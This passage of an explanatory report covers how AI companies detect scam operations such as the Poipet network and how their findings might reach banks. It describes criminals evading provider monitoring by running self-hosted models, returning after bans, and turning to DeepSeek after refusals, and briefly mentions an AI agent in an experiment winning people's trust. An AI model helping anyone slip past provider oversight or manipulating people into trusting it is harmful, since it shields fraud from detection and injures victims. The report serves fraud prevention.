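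OpenAI started investigating the Poipet network after a lead from WhatsApp, and later shared further warning signs with industry partners and the authorities. WhatsApp could see accounts contacting strangers, while OpenAI could see the network's staff writing scripts and forging documents, so each had evidence the other lacked.

Closing accounts does not always stop an operator for long. In an unrelated case involving biological research, Anthropic shut down a platform that gave users covert access to Claude, and its operator returned within days.

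### Models on private machines

The attackers Google described combined leading commercial models with ones they hosted themselves, where no AI company could monitor them. Anthropic reports a similar case outside crime, in which a developer used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The platform ran on local models, so closing his account ended his access to Claude but didn't shut the platform down. A scammer could likewise design a system with a commercial model and run the conversations on a private one.

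Refusals may encourage that choice. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a hacker who used DeepSeek for tasks that Western AI services had refused. Conversation is also less demanding than hacking. The agent in the WhatsApp experiment gained people's trust with models from 2025, so a scammer may not need the best model available.

However, using another company's hosted model doesn't give a criminal the privacy of running one themselves. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. A criminal who chose either service to avoid Anthropic might therefore have sent it evidence of the scam anyway.

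Many criminals have kept using the large commercial AI services. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports on logs that hackers accidentally exposed, in which most of the models were closed, meaning users cannot download them. The sample includes only hackers who made this mistake, so more cautious criminals may well choose differently.

Private models can leave records too, but on the operator's equipment instead of a company's servers. Cisco Talos, a security research group, notes that programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave logs of users' prompts on the computers where the programs run. Software that runs a private model may keep similar logs. Those logs would help police who had already found the operator's computer, but they would not give early warning, and the operator could have deleted them.

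### Getting the findings to a bank

Neither OpenAI's account of the Poipet network nor Anthropic's account of the dating apps names a bank or a financial intelligence unit among the recipients of its findings. Both companies say more generally that they share information with industry partners and authorities, so a financial intelligence unit could have received the findings directly or through the police. The accounts don't show whether anyone who could stop a payment received the information in time.

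Financial firms could directly use some of what AI companies find. The Poipet scammers told victims to send screenshots of their transfers or account details as proof of payment. If a scammer pasted one into ChatGPT, it could reveal a mule account while money was still arriving. Anthropic also found a Russian-speaking criminal whose bots opened accounts at crypto exchanges and marketplaces, got them through identity checks and stored them for later. An exchange that received a list of those accounts could review them before anyone used them.

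The indicators Anthropic published for the dating apps are mostly web domains, app names and network addresses. These help app stores and security teams more than banks, which need account numbers, payee names or wallet addresses to match against payments.

Banks' existing channels, such as suspicious activity reports and section 314(b), were designed around financial firms. An AI company could instead go to the police, who could contact the bank or FinCEN's Rapid Response Program. That adds at least one step before anyone can freeze an account. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime already brings banks and technology firms together, so they might be able to agree on a faster route there.

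A direct channel would also carry mistaken warnings. Squire's 1,200 marketplace conversations were research, but to an AI company they could have looked like a busy scam. If a bank froze accounts on every warning, it could lock out innocent people. It could more safely use the warning as one input to its risk score and phone a customer who was about to pay the flagged account.
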